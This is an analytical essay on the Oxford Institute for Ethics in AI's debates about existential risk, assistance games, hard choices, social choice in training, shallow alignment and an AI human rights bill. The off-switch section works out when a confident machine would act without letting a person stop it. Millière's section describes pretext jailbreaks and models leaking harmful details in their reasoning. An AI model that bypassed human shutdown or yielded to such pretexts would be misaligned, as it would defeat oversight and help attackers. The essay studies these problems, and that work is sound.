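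Utilitarianism affects how much weight extinction gets, especially when its supporters count the welfare of everyone who might live in the far future. But extinction would also kill the about eight billion people alive now. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in a hundred can find it urgent without any theory of total welfare, while someone who puts it at one in a billion can reasonably work on something else. The objections to preference utilitarianism are strong, but to show that people overrate the danger, Ober and Tasioulas have to rely mainly on their doubts about the forecasts.

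### When the values conflict

Suppose a powerful AI system would speed up the search for new medicines but also put millions of people out of meaningful work. A utilitarian can try to estimate both effects on one scale and publish the sum for others to check. Tasioulas has no such scale. He would say that some answers are clearly wrong, that several others may be acceptable, and that informed citizens should deliberate together and choose among the acceptable ones. Their choice also shapes their community's character. His approach makes clear who should decide, but it is much less helpful to a citizen deciding how to vote.

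Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that the utilitarian method counts everyone's welfare equally and, by reducing the need for judgement, leaves officials less room to favour themselves. A utilitarian can add that every decision gives some weight to each side, so we may as well state the weights. Ober and Tasioulas answer with Aristotle's advice to seek only as much precision as a subject allows. For example, a figure for the value of meaningful work might be a guess even if it looks rigorous.

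They also call utilitarian calculation a "double fantasy", because people can neither survey all their options nor sacrifice their own interests whenever that would increase the total. The usual reply is that utilitarianism is a standard for judging acts, and that people can follow simpler rules from day to day. The objection is even weaker for AI, which can compare far more options than a person can and may have no interests of its own to sacrifice. The objections about the lions and the lack of a common scale are much stronger.

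Pluralism also complicates Ober and Tasioulas's own ranking of risks. When they call existential risk over-hyped relative to threats to democracy and work, they are comparing very different values. Their theory allows such comparisons in clear cases, but nearly everything on Tasioulas's list, from friendship to self-government, requires people to be alive. Survival can therefore be a condition for the other values without being a master value. Ober and Tasioulas open their chapter on regulation with Aristotle's remark that the state came about as a means of "securing life itself" and continues in order to secure the good life. In his Oxford profile, Tasioulas similarly hoped that liberal democracies and countries such as China could agree on minimal global safeguards against "the worst kind of horrors".

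## Whether human values can be specified for a machine

Stuart Russell gave a colloquium for the institute, "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", in February 2025, three years after Tasioulas criticised his theory of value. The other speakers, according to the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Colloquium*, were Nigel Shadbolt, Ruth Chang, who holds the university's chair of jurisprudence, and Caroline Green, now the institute's director of research. Russell's abstract began with Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that people would eventually lose control of machines that surpassed them. Russell argued that Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think that doom was inevitable.

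Russell traced the danger to the way people give machines their goals. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and someone who writes down an objective for a very capable machine may likewise get exactly what they wrote. According to the *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* by Michael Cheng, a doctoral candidate at the institute, Russell proposed the same remedy as in his book, a machine that starts out unsure what people want. He also doubted that AGI would arrive within ten years, partly because current models could not stop to think about a hard question. That reason was already out of date, since in 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering.

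### Why an uncertain machine would ask first

Russell's assistance game has at least two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a range of guesses and a probability for each, watches what the person does, revises the probabilities and then acts. The formal version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a solution as the pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff over time.

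*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the simplest example. A machine can take some action, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine estimates a probability of 0.8 that the action is worth +10 to her and 0.2 that it is worth −20.

- Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
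- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if she always judges correctly, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the machine does best by asking, and it has no reason to disable its off switch, even without a rule about obedience. A machine that was certain the action was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and asking would risk the person switching the machine off by mistake.

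Suppose that, with probability e, the person misjudges whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4, the value of acting without asking, only while e is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the machine does better by going ahead without her. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler shut it down.

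The threshold falls as the machine grows more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will ask a person only if they err less than about 2 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect judge, asking gains just 0.2, which a short delay could outweigh. A machine that learns from people will usually become more confident, so its reason to defer will tend to weaken over time. That is harmless if the confidence is justified, but a machine that is confidently wrong is the one people most need to switch off. However, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine that is very uncertain about what people want will defer so often that it is little use to them.

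The calculation also assumes that the person's answer depends on whether the action is good. If she decided at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. The machine therefore needs an accurate model of how people's choices relate to what they want, which is difficult because people can be confused, tired or under someone else's influence. In Oxford, Russell listed several such difficulties as open questions. He asked whether a machine should respect preferences that others have manipulated for their own benefit, whether it should serve its designer, its user or everybody, and how much future generations should count. He also complained that many AI researchers make utilitarian assumptions without saying so, which brings him closer to Tasioulas than their published disagreement suggests.

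"Provably beneficial" is thus a conditional claim. The proofs describe what a machine with this objective would do, but do not establish whether anyone can build one. Researchers have made some progress, moving from small grid worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons, to an environment with around 10^400, described in *AssistanceZero* (2025). But *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) includes a proof that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best achievable payoff in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Russell's argument explains very well what is wrong with fixed objectives, but is less developed as a plan for building an alternative.

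### Pie, sorbet and the small-improvement argument

Cheng's account of the colloquium leaves out Chang's contribution, but Chang had given her own colloquium, "Two Mistakes in AI Design?", two weeks earlier, on 13 February, with Tasioulas among the speakers. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes both mistakes. Chang is a professor in the Faculty of Law, but the institute's team page does not list her, so she is better described as a guest than as a member.

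One problem Chang identified is the use of a measurable stand-in for a value. A hiring program might look for the best candidate by comparing CVs with those of existing staff, and so mark down good applicants who don't resemble them. Russell would agree with much of this, and Chang quoted his warning that with AI you get what you ask for and not necessarily what you want. She proposed building small, specialised systems that work with the values themselves.

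The other mistake, in Chang's view, is to assume that in a trade-off one option must be better than the other, worse, or equally good. Almost everyone who builds decision-making machines assumes this. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". Tasioulas would call such options incommensurable, but Chang insists that they can still be compared. She uses "incommensurable" only for things that no common unit can measure, and points out that even some of these can be compared, since a lifetime's achievement is plainly worth more than an apple pie.

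In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) defends the fourth possibility with the small-improvement argument. Her example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which all that matters is which tastes better to you now.

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to you than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to you than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better to you than the sorbet.
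4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, we could replace the pie with the sorbet in step 2, and the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet. Step 3 rules that out, so they are not equally good.
5. Therefore the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse and not equally good.

No single utility function can represent these judgements. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. By step 1, neither the pie nor the sorbet can have the higher number, so their numbers must be equal. By step 2, the pie with cream has a higher number than the pie alone. It must then also have a higher number than the sorbet, which contradicts step 3.

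This matters in practice because many machines choose by scoring their options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car usually picks its path. Engineers assign weights to safety, comfort, progress and energy use, the software combines these factors into one score for each path, and the car takes the path with the best score. This method always produces a best path or a tie, however delicate the trade-off between the passenger's comfort and a cyclist's risk.

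The usual objection is that hard choices only reflect ignorance: the sorbet may really be slightly better, and you can't tell. If so, Russell's machine can already handle such choices, because it is built to be uncertain about what people want. Chang replies that you have authority over how things taste to you, so there is no hidden fact for you to miss. This is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, where nobody can foresee how either life would go, though Chang thinks that once we accept parity in matters of taste, we have little reason to exclude it elsewhere. Wang makes a better point about larger choices. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, and even perfect forecasts of both outcomes would probably have left him torn.

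If Chang is right, the assistance game doesn't account for hard choices. Asking was worth 8 in the example because the person knew whether the action was worth +10 or −20. In a hard choice, there is no such number for her to know. Suppose she picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. She may have preferred it all along, picked it at random, or talked herself into it after some thought. These look the same from outside, as Wang points out, so a machine that treats her choice as evidence of a settled preference may learn something false.

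### Three ways to make room for hard choices

One reply is to give the machine a partial ordering instead of a single ranking, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Engineers already do something like this when they compute a Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Researchers used this method when they simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They discarded the policies that were worse than another in every respect and left officials to choose among the rest by weighing total deaths against fairness between regions.

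But a Pareto front rules out too few options. Wang gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, so both options stay on the front, even though the choice is easy. A more useful partial ordering would need someone to supply the judgement that some gains easily outweigh some losses.

Like Russell, Chang would have the machine ask the person, but for a different reason. She thinks a person can do more than report a preference. She can also commit to an option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. By committing to a life with Harry, you make him the right partner for you, even if he was only on a par with Tom beforehand. Chang thinks machines can predict such commitments but never make them for us. She has a grant from the public funder UK Research and Innovation to work on software along these lines with the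 Oxford roboticist Nick Hawes and others. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment program that would detect when two candidates were on a par and hand the decision to the hiring committee, whose answer would also shape later decisions. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models. Chang and Russell are also involved in an early-stage project on hard choices in military command, led by Bryce Goodman, whom the institute lists as a doctoral candidate.

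Asking takes time, which a car about to hit something doesn't have. It also takes attention, and people who are asked too many questions will stop reading them.

The third reply is to replace one utility function with several. Wang suggests giving a machine a set of reward functions, each with slightly different but reasonable weights, and letting it prefer one option to another only when all the functions agree. Suppose one function gives the pie 7, the pie with cream 7.2 and the sorbet 6, while another gives them 6, 6.2 and 7. Both rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but they disagree about whether the pie is better than the sorbet, even with cream added. The set can represent these judgements, which a single function could not, so the mathematical problem is solvable. Wang presents the idea as a concept, not a tested design, and it leaves open who decides which weights are reasonable.

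Chang would probably say that this still misses something. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that some advanced systems allow for incomplete rankings, but she thinks it is always permissible to flip a coin between options that can't be compared, and never permissible, on the merits alone, between options on a par. The rule against flipping a coin seems right for deciding whether to have children, but it is hard to believe for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, or choosing a dessert. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, since in both cases the machine should notice that it has no basis for a ranking and, when the stakes are high, consult someone.

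Some of Chang's criticism also applies less to chatbots than to other machines. A language model can tell a user that law and philosophy are both good careers for her and that the choice between them is hard. Wang doubts that the model is really weighing anything when it does this, but a user who wanted advice still gets roughly what Chang recommends.

### How much misalignment a hard choice causes

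In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang said that if AI research stays on its present course, "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". The interviewer asked whether misaligned machines would go wrong only in hard cases. She answered by comparing them to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

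This is a real loss, and it would be larger if millions of people took advice from the same few systems. But it isn't the kind of misalignment that worries Russell. By definition, a machine that settles a hard choice for us picks something no worse than the alternative. Catastrophes are easy cases, because every reasonable way of weighing liberty against equality, or comfort against achievement, ranks the survival of humanity above a few more paperclips. Reward functions with any of those weights would give the same ranking. Russell's difficulty is getting even the easy judgements into the machine in a form that survives when it becomes very capable. Chang's argument adds little to that difficulty. It is much stronger as a reason not to let machines run our lives, which is closer to what the institute's philosophers usually worry about.

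Chang seems unmoved by the fear that current technology might lead to an AGI that obliterates us, a fear she calls "surprisingly resilient". But she thinks alignment is the most important open problem in AI, and she told her Oxford audience that solving it would also provide safety and control.

### Three voters and no winner

A chatbot has millions of users who disagree with one another. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has argued that its developers should borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the institute as Head of Technical AI Engagement, according to *Newly appointed Head of Technical AI Engagement joins Oxford University's Institute* from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He listed the institute as an affiliation in 2024.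 Carnegie Mellon's page *Vincent Conitzer* still mentions the post, but the institute no longer lists him on its team, so he has probably left.

His case appears in Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which Russell also co-wrote. Its main subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. Human raters say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score highly. The method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct score.

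Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. It could argue for one side, set out both sides or decline to answer. Three raters rank these options as follows.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Argue | Both sides | Decline |
| Ben | Both sides | Decline | Argue |
| Cara | Decline | Argue | Both sides |

Ana and Cara prefer arguing to setting out both sides, Ana and Ben prefer setting out both sides to declining, and Ben and Cara prefer declining to arguing. Each rater is consistent, but the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. No reward model can match all three majorities, because arguing would have to score higher than setting out both sides, which would have to score higher than declining, which would have to score higher than arguing.

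Voting theorists have known about such cycles for centuries. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Suppose a method works for every combination of individual rankings, always produces a complete and consistent order, puts A above B if everyone does, and orders A and B based only on how people rank those two. Then it must copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that designers should relax the last condition. There are many ways to do so, and they can give different results. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules produce three different winners.

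Developers who ignore all this still end up using a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the standard training method, given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. With three options, Borda gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Ana, Ben and Cara's rankings give every answer a total of three points, so the reward model would score the answers equally, as if nobody minded which one the chatbot gave.

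Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be one reason chatbots can sound bland. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the result. Conitzer and colleagues explain the general problem with a vote about dinner in which each person names one favourite. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48. But if someone counts the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins. A language model can produce endless paraphrases of the same answer, so developers should expect this often. Raters can also cheat by exaggerating. If two people give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, he can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median would prevent this, since it stays at 6 either way.

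Some of these faults have known remedies, such as letting the chatbot vary its answers, so that in the example it would give each of the three a third of the time. But comparisons record which answer a person prefers and not how strongly, and no voting rule can recover that missing information. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparisons while differing in how much total satisfaction each answer would bring. This complicates Tasioulas's complaint that the field maximises preferences, because developers who train on simple comparisons are doing something more like holding an election, often without knowing which voting rule they are using.

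Social choice theory can't determine who should vote, or whether a majority is entitled to what it wants. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the first question at length and suggest borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, with one ranking of the possible answers for fairness, one for honesty and one for kindness. This resembles Wang's set of reward functions, and a machine built this way could run into cycles and hard choices even when it served only one person.

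### When a model's norms conflict

The institute lists Raphaël Millière, an Associate Professor of Theoretical Philosophy, as a team member but gives no starting date. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he sets aside the question of whose values to choose. Companies have mostly settled on the norms that chatbots should be helpful, honest and harmless, which he thinks are a reasonable minimum. But he argues that training does not teach a model what to do when these norms conflict.

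Attackers take advantage of this. A user who is refused a weapon recipe may claim to be a professor preparing an ethics class, or a student who will lose a debate without the material, so that refusing looks unhelpful. Millière compares this with a fraudster who calls an office pretending to be a colleague locked out of the system before a deadline. An employee can stop to consider what would happen if she refused and whether there is a safer way to help. A model without that capacity follows whichever norm the wording of the request makes most prominent. These are not hard choices in Chang's sense, because helping a student win a debate is clearly not on a par with keeping someone from building a bomb.

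Millière relies partly on studies of training, which suggest that fine-tuning on human preferences mainly changes the first few words of a model's reply to a sensitive request and leaves its underlying abilities intact. A small amount of further training can then bring the harmful behaviour back, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. Companies can patch each attack as it appears, but a different attack can still work.

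The rest comes from his own tests of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If models fail because they don't deliberate, a model that does should do better. But R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful material. At other times it refused in its final answer after giving the dangerous details in its visible reasoning. OpenAI's o1 resisted attacks better than its predecessor on one standard test, but still failed to stop 28 per cent of the most effective ones. It did slightly worse than the older model on a public platform where volunteers try to break models.

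Both models are now old, so those failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Millière himself describes a method that could weaken his conclusion. OpenAI trained o1 to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before replying, which made it better at blocking harmful requests and less likely to refuse innocent ones. Millière welcomes this as a step towards the deliberation he wants. The result also suggests a simpler explanation for R1's failures, namely that its developers had trained it to reason mainly about problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and much less about safety.

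His comparison with people is harder to assess. He admits that fraudsters fool people too, especially people who are rushed or frightened, and argues that people do better when they have time to think. But an attacker can try thousands of versions of a request on a chatbot that has no memory of the earlier ones, while an office worker gets one suspicious call. Some of the difference may come from this rather than from a lack of moral reasoning.

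Millière says that today's language models fall far short of the abilities people associate with existential risk. He still thinks this kind of failure could have "catastrophic consequences" if future models can help someone design a dangerous virus. In the scenario he describes, a person who means harm persuades a model to help, and the model doesn't need goals of its own.

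## Human rights, democratic control and decisions reserved for people

Even if engineers could teach a machine everything people value, someone would still have to choose which decisions to give it. Several people at the institute think that some decisions should be left to people however good the machines become, and that citizens, rather than AI companies, should say which ones. This political half of the institute's agenda has led some members and fellows from philosophy into international law.

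### The right to a human decision

A right to a human decision would entitle people to have a person, not a machine, make certain decisions about them. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and a fellow at the institute, defines its scope in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). He would apply it to decisions with serious consequences, such as those about immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not to the order of posts in a social media feed. Officials could still use AI if a person effectively supervised it, or if those affected could appeal to a person with the power to change the result. The right would also cover recommendations that officials routinely follow, since otherwise a clerk could sign whatever the machine produced.

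Tasioulas made the philosophical case in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argued that people who ask whether AI could replace judges focus too much on whether its verdicts would match the law and too little on how it would reach them. He asked whether a court could explain the decision, whether anyone would be accountable for it, and what would happen to the reciprocity between citizens who judge one another.

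A defendant can only dispute reasons she understands. If a judge adds six months because he believes she planned the theft, she can bring evidence that she didn't, but a program's risk score of 7.3 gives her no reason to dispute. A judge also has to defend the sentence as his own and could one day stand trial under the same law, whereas a program can't take responsibility for anything. In his University of Oxford profile, Tasioulas asked whether cutting costs should come before people's right to a trial by their peers, and what it would mean for technology to have authority over people.

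The argument from reasons will probably weaken as AI improves. A language model can already write a clear judgment that addresses the evidence. Shany wants explanations to be intelligible and also authentic, meaning that they reflect how the system really reached its result, and a fluent model may fail that second test. But human judges can fail it too. A judge who dislikes a defendant's accent won't mention it in his judgment, and may not know that it influenced him. A lawyer can at least test a program by changing one detail of the case, running it again and seeing whether the sentence changes.

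The argument from accountability also has limits. A government can make an official answer for a program's decisions, although Shany warns of a "many hands" problem, in which so many organisations contributed to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Defendants can rarely hold a judge personally responsible either. They can usually appeal instead, and a court could also let them appeal a machine's decision to a person.

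The case for human judges rests mostly on reciprocity, because reciprocity doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. This argument is most convincing for criminal punishment, where a community condemns one of its own members. It is much less convincing for a clerk who applies tax rates to a return, and Shany accepts that machines can calculate taxes and issue parking tickets, provided people can challenge mistakes.

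### When the machine does better

Tasioulas is content for a machine to diagnose patients if it is accurate. Shany would require human involvement in life-and-death medical decisions even if the patient agreed to leave them to a machine. These positions are compatible, because whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, while whether to keep treating a dying patient depends on what the patient values. Suppose a program misses 4 tumours in 100 and a radiologist misses 10. A patient who insists on the radiologist takes a bigger risk, but the risk is mostly her own. A hospital that imposed that risk on all its patients would be harder to defend.

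In court, reserving decisions for human judges may harm other people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examines bail decisions in New York City. It estimates that an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and Tasioulas would add that a bail decision involves more than a prediction. But even a fraction of that reduction would keep many people, who also have rights, out of jail.

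A court could compromise by having the machine recommend and the judge decide. To satisfy Shany, the judge must be free to disagree with the machine and must sometimes do so. But each disagreement may let the judge's own bias back in, so the court must give up some of the judge's discretion or some of the machine's consistency.

Shany would generally let people choose whether to exercise the right by opting out of automated decisions, and he would usually respect a clear preference for the machine. But he thinks consent is not enough in criminal cases, because society has an interest in keeping people closely involved and because AI systems can manipulate people into consenting. For similar reasons, he objects to the exceptions in the European Union's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions but allows them with a person's explicit consent.

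This rule is hard to justify to some defendants. A woman from a minority group that local judges sentence more harshly than others might have good evidence that the program would treat her more fairly, and ask for it. Under Shany's rule she would still go before the judge, for the good of society, and an argument from reciprocity between citizens supports the same result. It would be fairer to let her choose the program and keep the right to appeal to a human. The American law professor Aziz Huq went further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), arguing that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

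Neither Tasioulas nor Shany claims the right is absolute. Tasioulas said his concerns about process do not rule out AI judges in every context, and Shany would let governments limit the right by law for a legitimate purpose, if the limit is necessary and proportionate. Their arguments support a strong presumption in favour of human judges, which evidence about a particular court and program could overturn.

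### Shany's bill of rights

The right to a human decision is one of seven that Shany proposes for an international bill of rights. He wrote the paper as one of the first members of the institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in outside experts for applied projects. He consulted specialists at four meetings with partner centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria, but takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

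| Proposed right | Closest existing rights | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Health, education, the benefits of scientific progress | Access to systems that are safe, reliable and affordable |
| Privacy-related protection | Privacy | Rules for the whole life of a system, and a ban on some surveillance |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination | Protection when a system relies on indirect stand-ins for race or sex |
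| Transparency and explainability | Reasoned court judgments, access to information | Notice that an algorithm is in use, including by a company |
| Freedom from manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion | Protection from systems that exploit people's biases without fully controlling them |
| A human decision and human-to-human interaction | Due process in court | A general right to deal with a person when the stakes are high |
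| Accountability for harm | An effective remedy | Clearer responsibility when many organisations built or used a system |

States owe the main duties in human rights law, but private companies build most AI. Shany starts from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states should protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect rights, and both should help victims obtain a remedy. He wants the bill to explain what this requires of companies that develop or use AI. But he proposes to begin with a non-binding declaration, or "soft law", so the bill would not impose legal duties on companies at first.

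Shany intends the bill to supplement existing treaties, above all the 1966 covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Some human rights lawyers fear "rights inflation", in which each new right makes the others seem less important. They also worry that if campaigners ask for new rights, governments will conclude that the old ones don't apply to AI. Some of the specialists he consulted would rather let judges extend existing rights case by case. Shany replies that judges who do this create huge, vague rights, and that elected bodies have a better claim to make new law. His reply is strongest for the right to a human decision, which existing law hardly covers outside the courtroom, and weaker for privacy and discrimination, where he mostly wants existing rights set out in more detail.

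The specialists broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty on AI and human rights, partly because of the Trump administration's hostility to regulating AI. Shany takes hope from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was also soft law when the United Nations adopted it in 1948 and became the basis for the two covenants 18 years later. His other precedent, the business principles, influenced European legislation, but he describes efforts to turn them into a binding treaty as futile so far. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2025), he argued for acting now because safeguards might be too expensive or even impossible to add later. If he is right about that, waiting for soft law to become binding could take too long.

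### What the Human Rights Council adopted

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. The Institute for Ethics in AI had held its first summit on the same subject the day before. In the institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany called Resolution 63/15 the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Four earlier resolutions, from 2019 onwards, had dealt with new digital technologies in general.

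In the resolution's preamble, the Council lists AI's benefits in areas such as health and education, and its dangers, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, environmental damage and poor labour standards. It also calls for human dignity and agency to remain central to AI, with "meaningful human oversight" and access to remedies. In the 23 operative paragraphs, the Council affirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules. A Swiss news agency report, La Télé's *IA* (2026), adds that a human must check any decision in which AI plays a part, and that someone must be responsible for it.

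Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it "falls short in several ways". Unlike his own bill, it is addressed mostly to governments. If a program stops a woman's benefits, a government duty to ensure human oversight helps her, but it doesn't give her a right to demand that a person reconsider her case. The Council also asks states to take "appropriate" measures and to allow for national circumstances, which leaves each government to judge how much is enough.

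The resolution, like all Council resolutions, is a recommendation and is not legally binding. The same is true of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which Tech Brew's *The UN just passed its first resolution on AI* (2024) described as lacking much enforcement. The treaties the Council cites do bind the states that joined them, and because no member opposed the resolution, it may influence how courts read those treaties. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, withdrew from the Council in 2025. The UN's human rights office has to report on AI within a year, and the Council will discuss the subject next June.

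### Who gets to decide

Tasioulas doesn't want to leave these choices to lawyers or engineers. In the University of Oxford profile, he warned against technology companies using their technical expertise to steer the development of AI, because much of what is at stake concerns values. An engineer can measure how often a program wrongly refuses a benefit claim, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in order to save money. Tasioulas thinks companies, universities and governments should explain the facts and then let the public make that judgement. He said that if he had unlimited funding, he would spend it on digital literacy and public engagement.

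His project with Hélène Landemore on a humanistic ethics of AI is partly about how the public could do this. Landemore is best known for *Open Democracy* (2020), in which she argues that assemblies of citizens chosen by lot should have a large share of political power. Such an assembly might spend several weekends hearing from judges, former prisoners and programmers before recommending whether courts should use sentencing software. AI could help by translating speeches or summarising thousands of submissions, though whoever designed the summaries would gain influence over the result.

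Landemore values these assemblies largely because people with different experiences notice different problems and so tend to reach better decisions. Tasioulas puts more weight on citizens' standing as equals. If a machine made better policy than any assembly, Landemore's argument would give us some reason to defer to it, but Tasioulas's would not.

Democratic control and human rights can also conflict. A majority might vote to use AI to watch a minority it distrusts, and a right to privacy exists partly to prevent that. Shany tries to reconcile the two by having democratic bodies decide exactly what each right covers. That works while the majority is reasonably fair, but rights are most useful when the majority is unfair.

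Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has worked on these questions in government. In *London Consultations*, Rivers describes her as the architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which set out five protections for Americans, including safe and effective systems and the option of a human alternative. The Blueprint was not binding, and the next administration abandoned it. At the institute, Nelson worked on how to apply ethical frameworks in practice, according to the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows*.

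The University of Oxford lists a panel she gave there in November 2025 as "AI and the State: governing technology, governing with technology". These two aims can conflict, because a government that uses a company's AI to pay benefits, police the streets and plan its defence has a reason to regulate that company lightly. Citizens who want control over AI therefore need some control over how their own government uses it.

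### Power over people's data

Carissa Véliz, one of the institute's philosophers, sees privacy as a defence against power of this kind. In *Privacy Is Power* (2020) she argued that companies and governments that collect personal data gain the ability to influence people, which threatens individual autonomy and democracy. She wants to reform the data economy as a whole, since individuals can't protect themselves by being careful. In *Prophecy* (2026) she extended the argument to predictions. If a bank refuses a loan because a program predicts a default, the bank never finds out whether the prediction was true, and the customer can't prove that he would have repaid the loan.

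Someone who suffers this kind of harm may struggle to get a court to recognise it. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law at Oxford who works on the regulation of AI, argued in *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) that the law fails people partly because it looks for material losses, such as stolen money. If a company passes on a patient's therapy notes, she may lose no money and still suffer a serious wrong. Cofone proposes liability for the loss of privacy itself. This would also give companies more reason to take care before anything goes wrong than if they had to pay only when a victim could show a financial loss.

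### Which catastrophes human rights law can cover

Catastrophic risk poses a further problem for lawyers because the harm has not happened yet. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who has no post at the institute, thinks human rights still apply to it. In September he warned the Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also called for red lines and independent safety checks (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

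A week later Türk published an open letter, described in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to prevent advanced models from getting around human safeguards. He argued that unchecked AI threatens the rights to life, food, health and security, and that the few states where the leading companies are based have a particular duty to control them. He wanted these states to make companies report serious incidents and to verify what the companies' systems can do. Shany's summary of the dangers in the preamble to Resolution 63/15 includes violence and harm but not loss of control.

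The right to life gives Türk a good legal basis. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, interpreted this right as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. The Committee discussed climate change, autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Shany, then a member, told the University of Oxford's *Accelerating AI Ethics* podcast (2025) that he had spent eight years on this UN work. A government would probably be failing in its duty to protect life if it knew that an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus, or could attack hospitals or power grids, and did nothing.

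Shany has made little use of this in his work on AI. When he warns of "catastrophic mistakes" in his white paper, his examples are a system that operates on the wrong organ or gives away everything a person owns. None of his seven rights is a general right to protection from unsafe AI. He treats safety mainly as a condition on the systems people should have access to, which would do little to protect people who never use AI from a pandemic that it helped to start. Nelson's Blueprint was better on this point because its first principle was protection from unsafe or ineffective systems. Shany could add a similar right without changing the rest of his bill.

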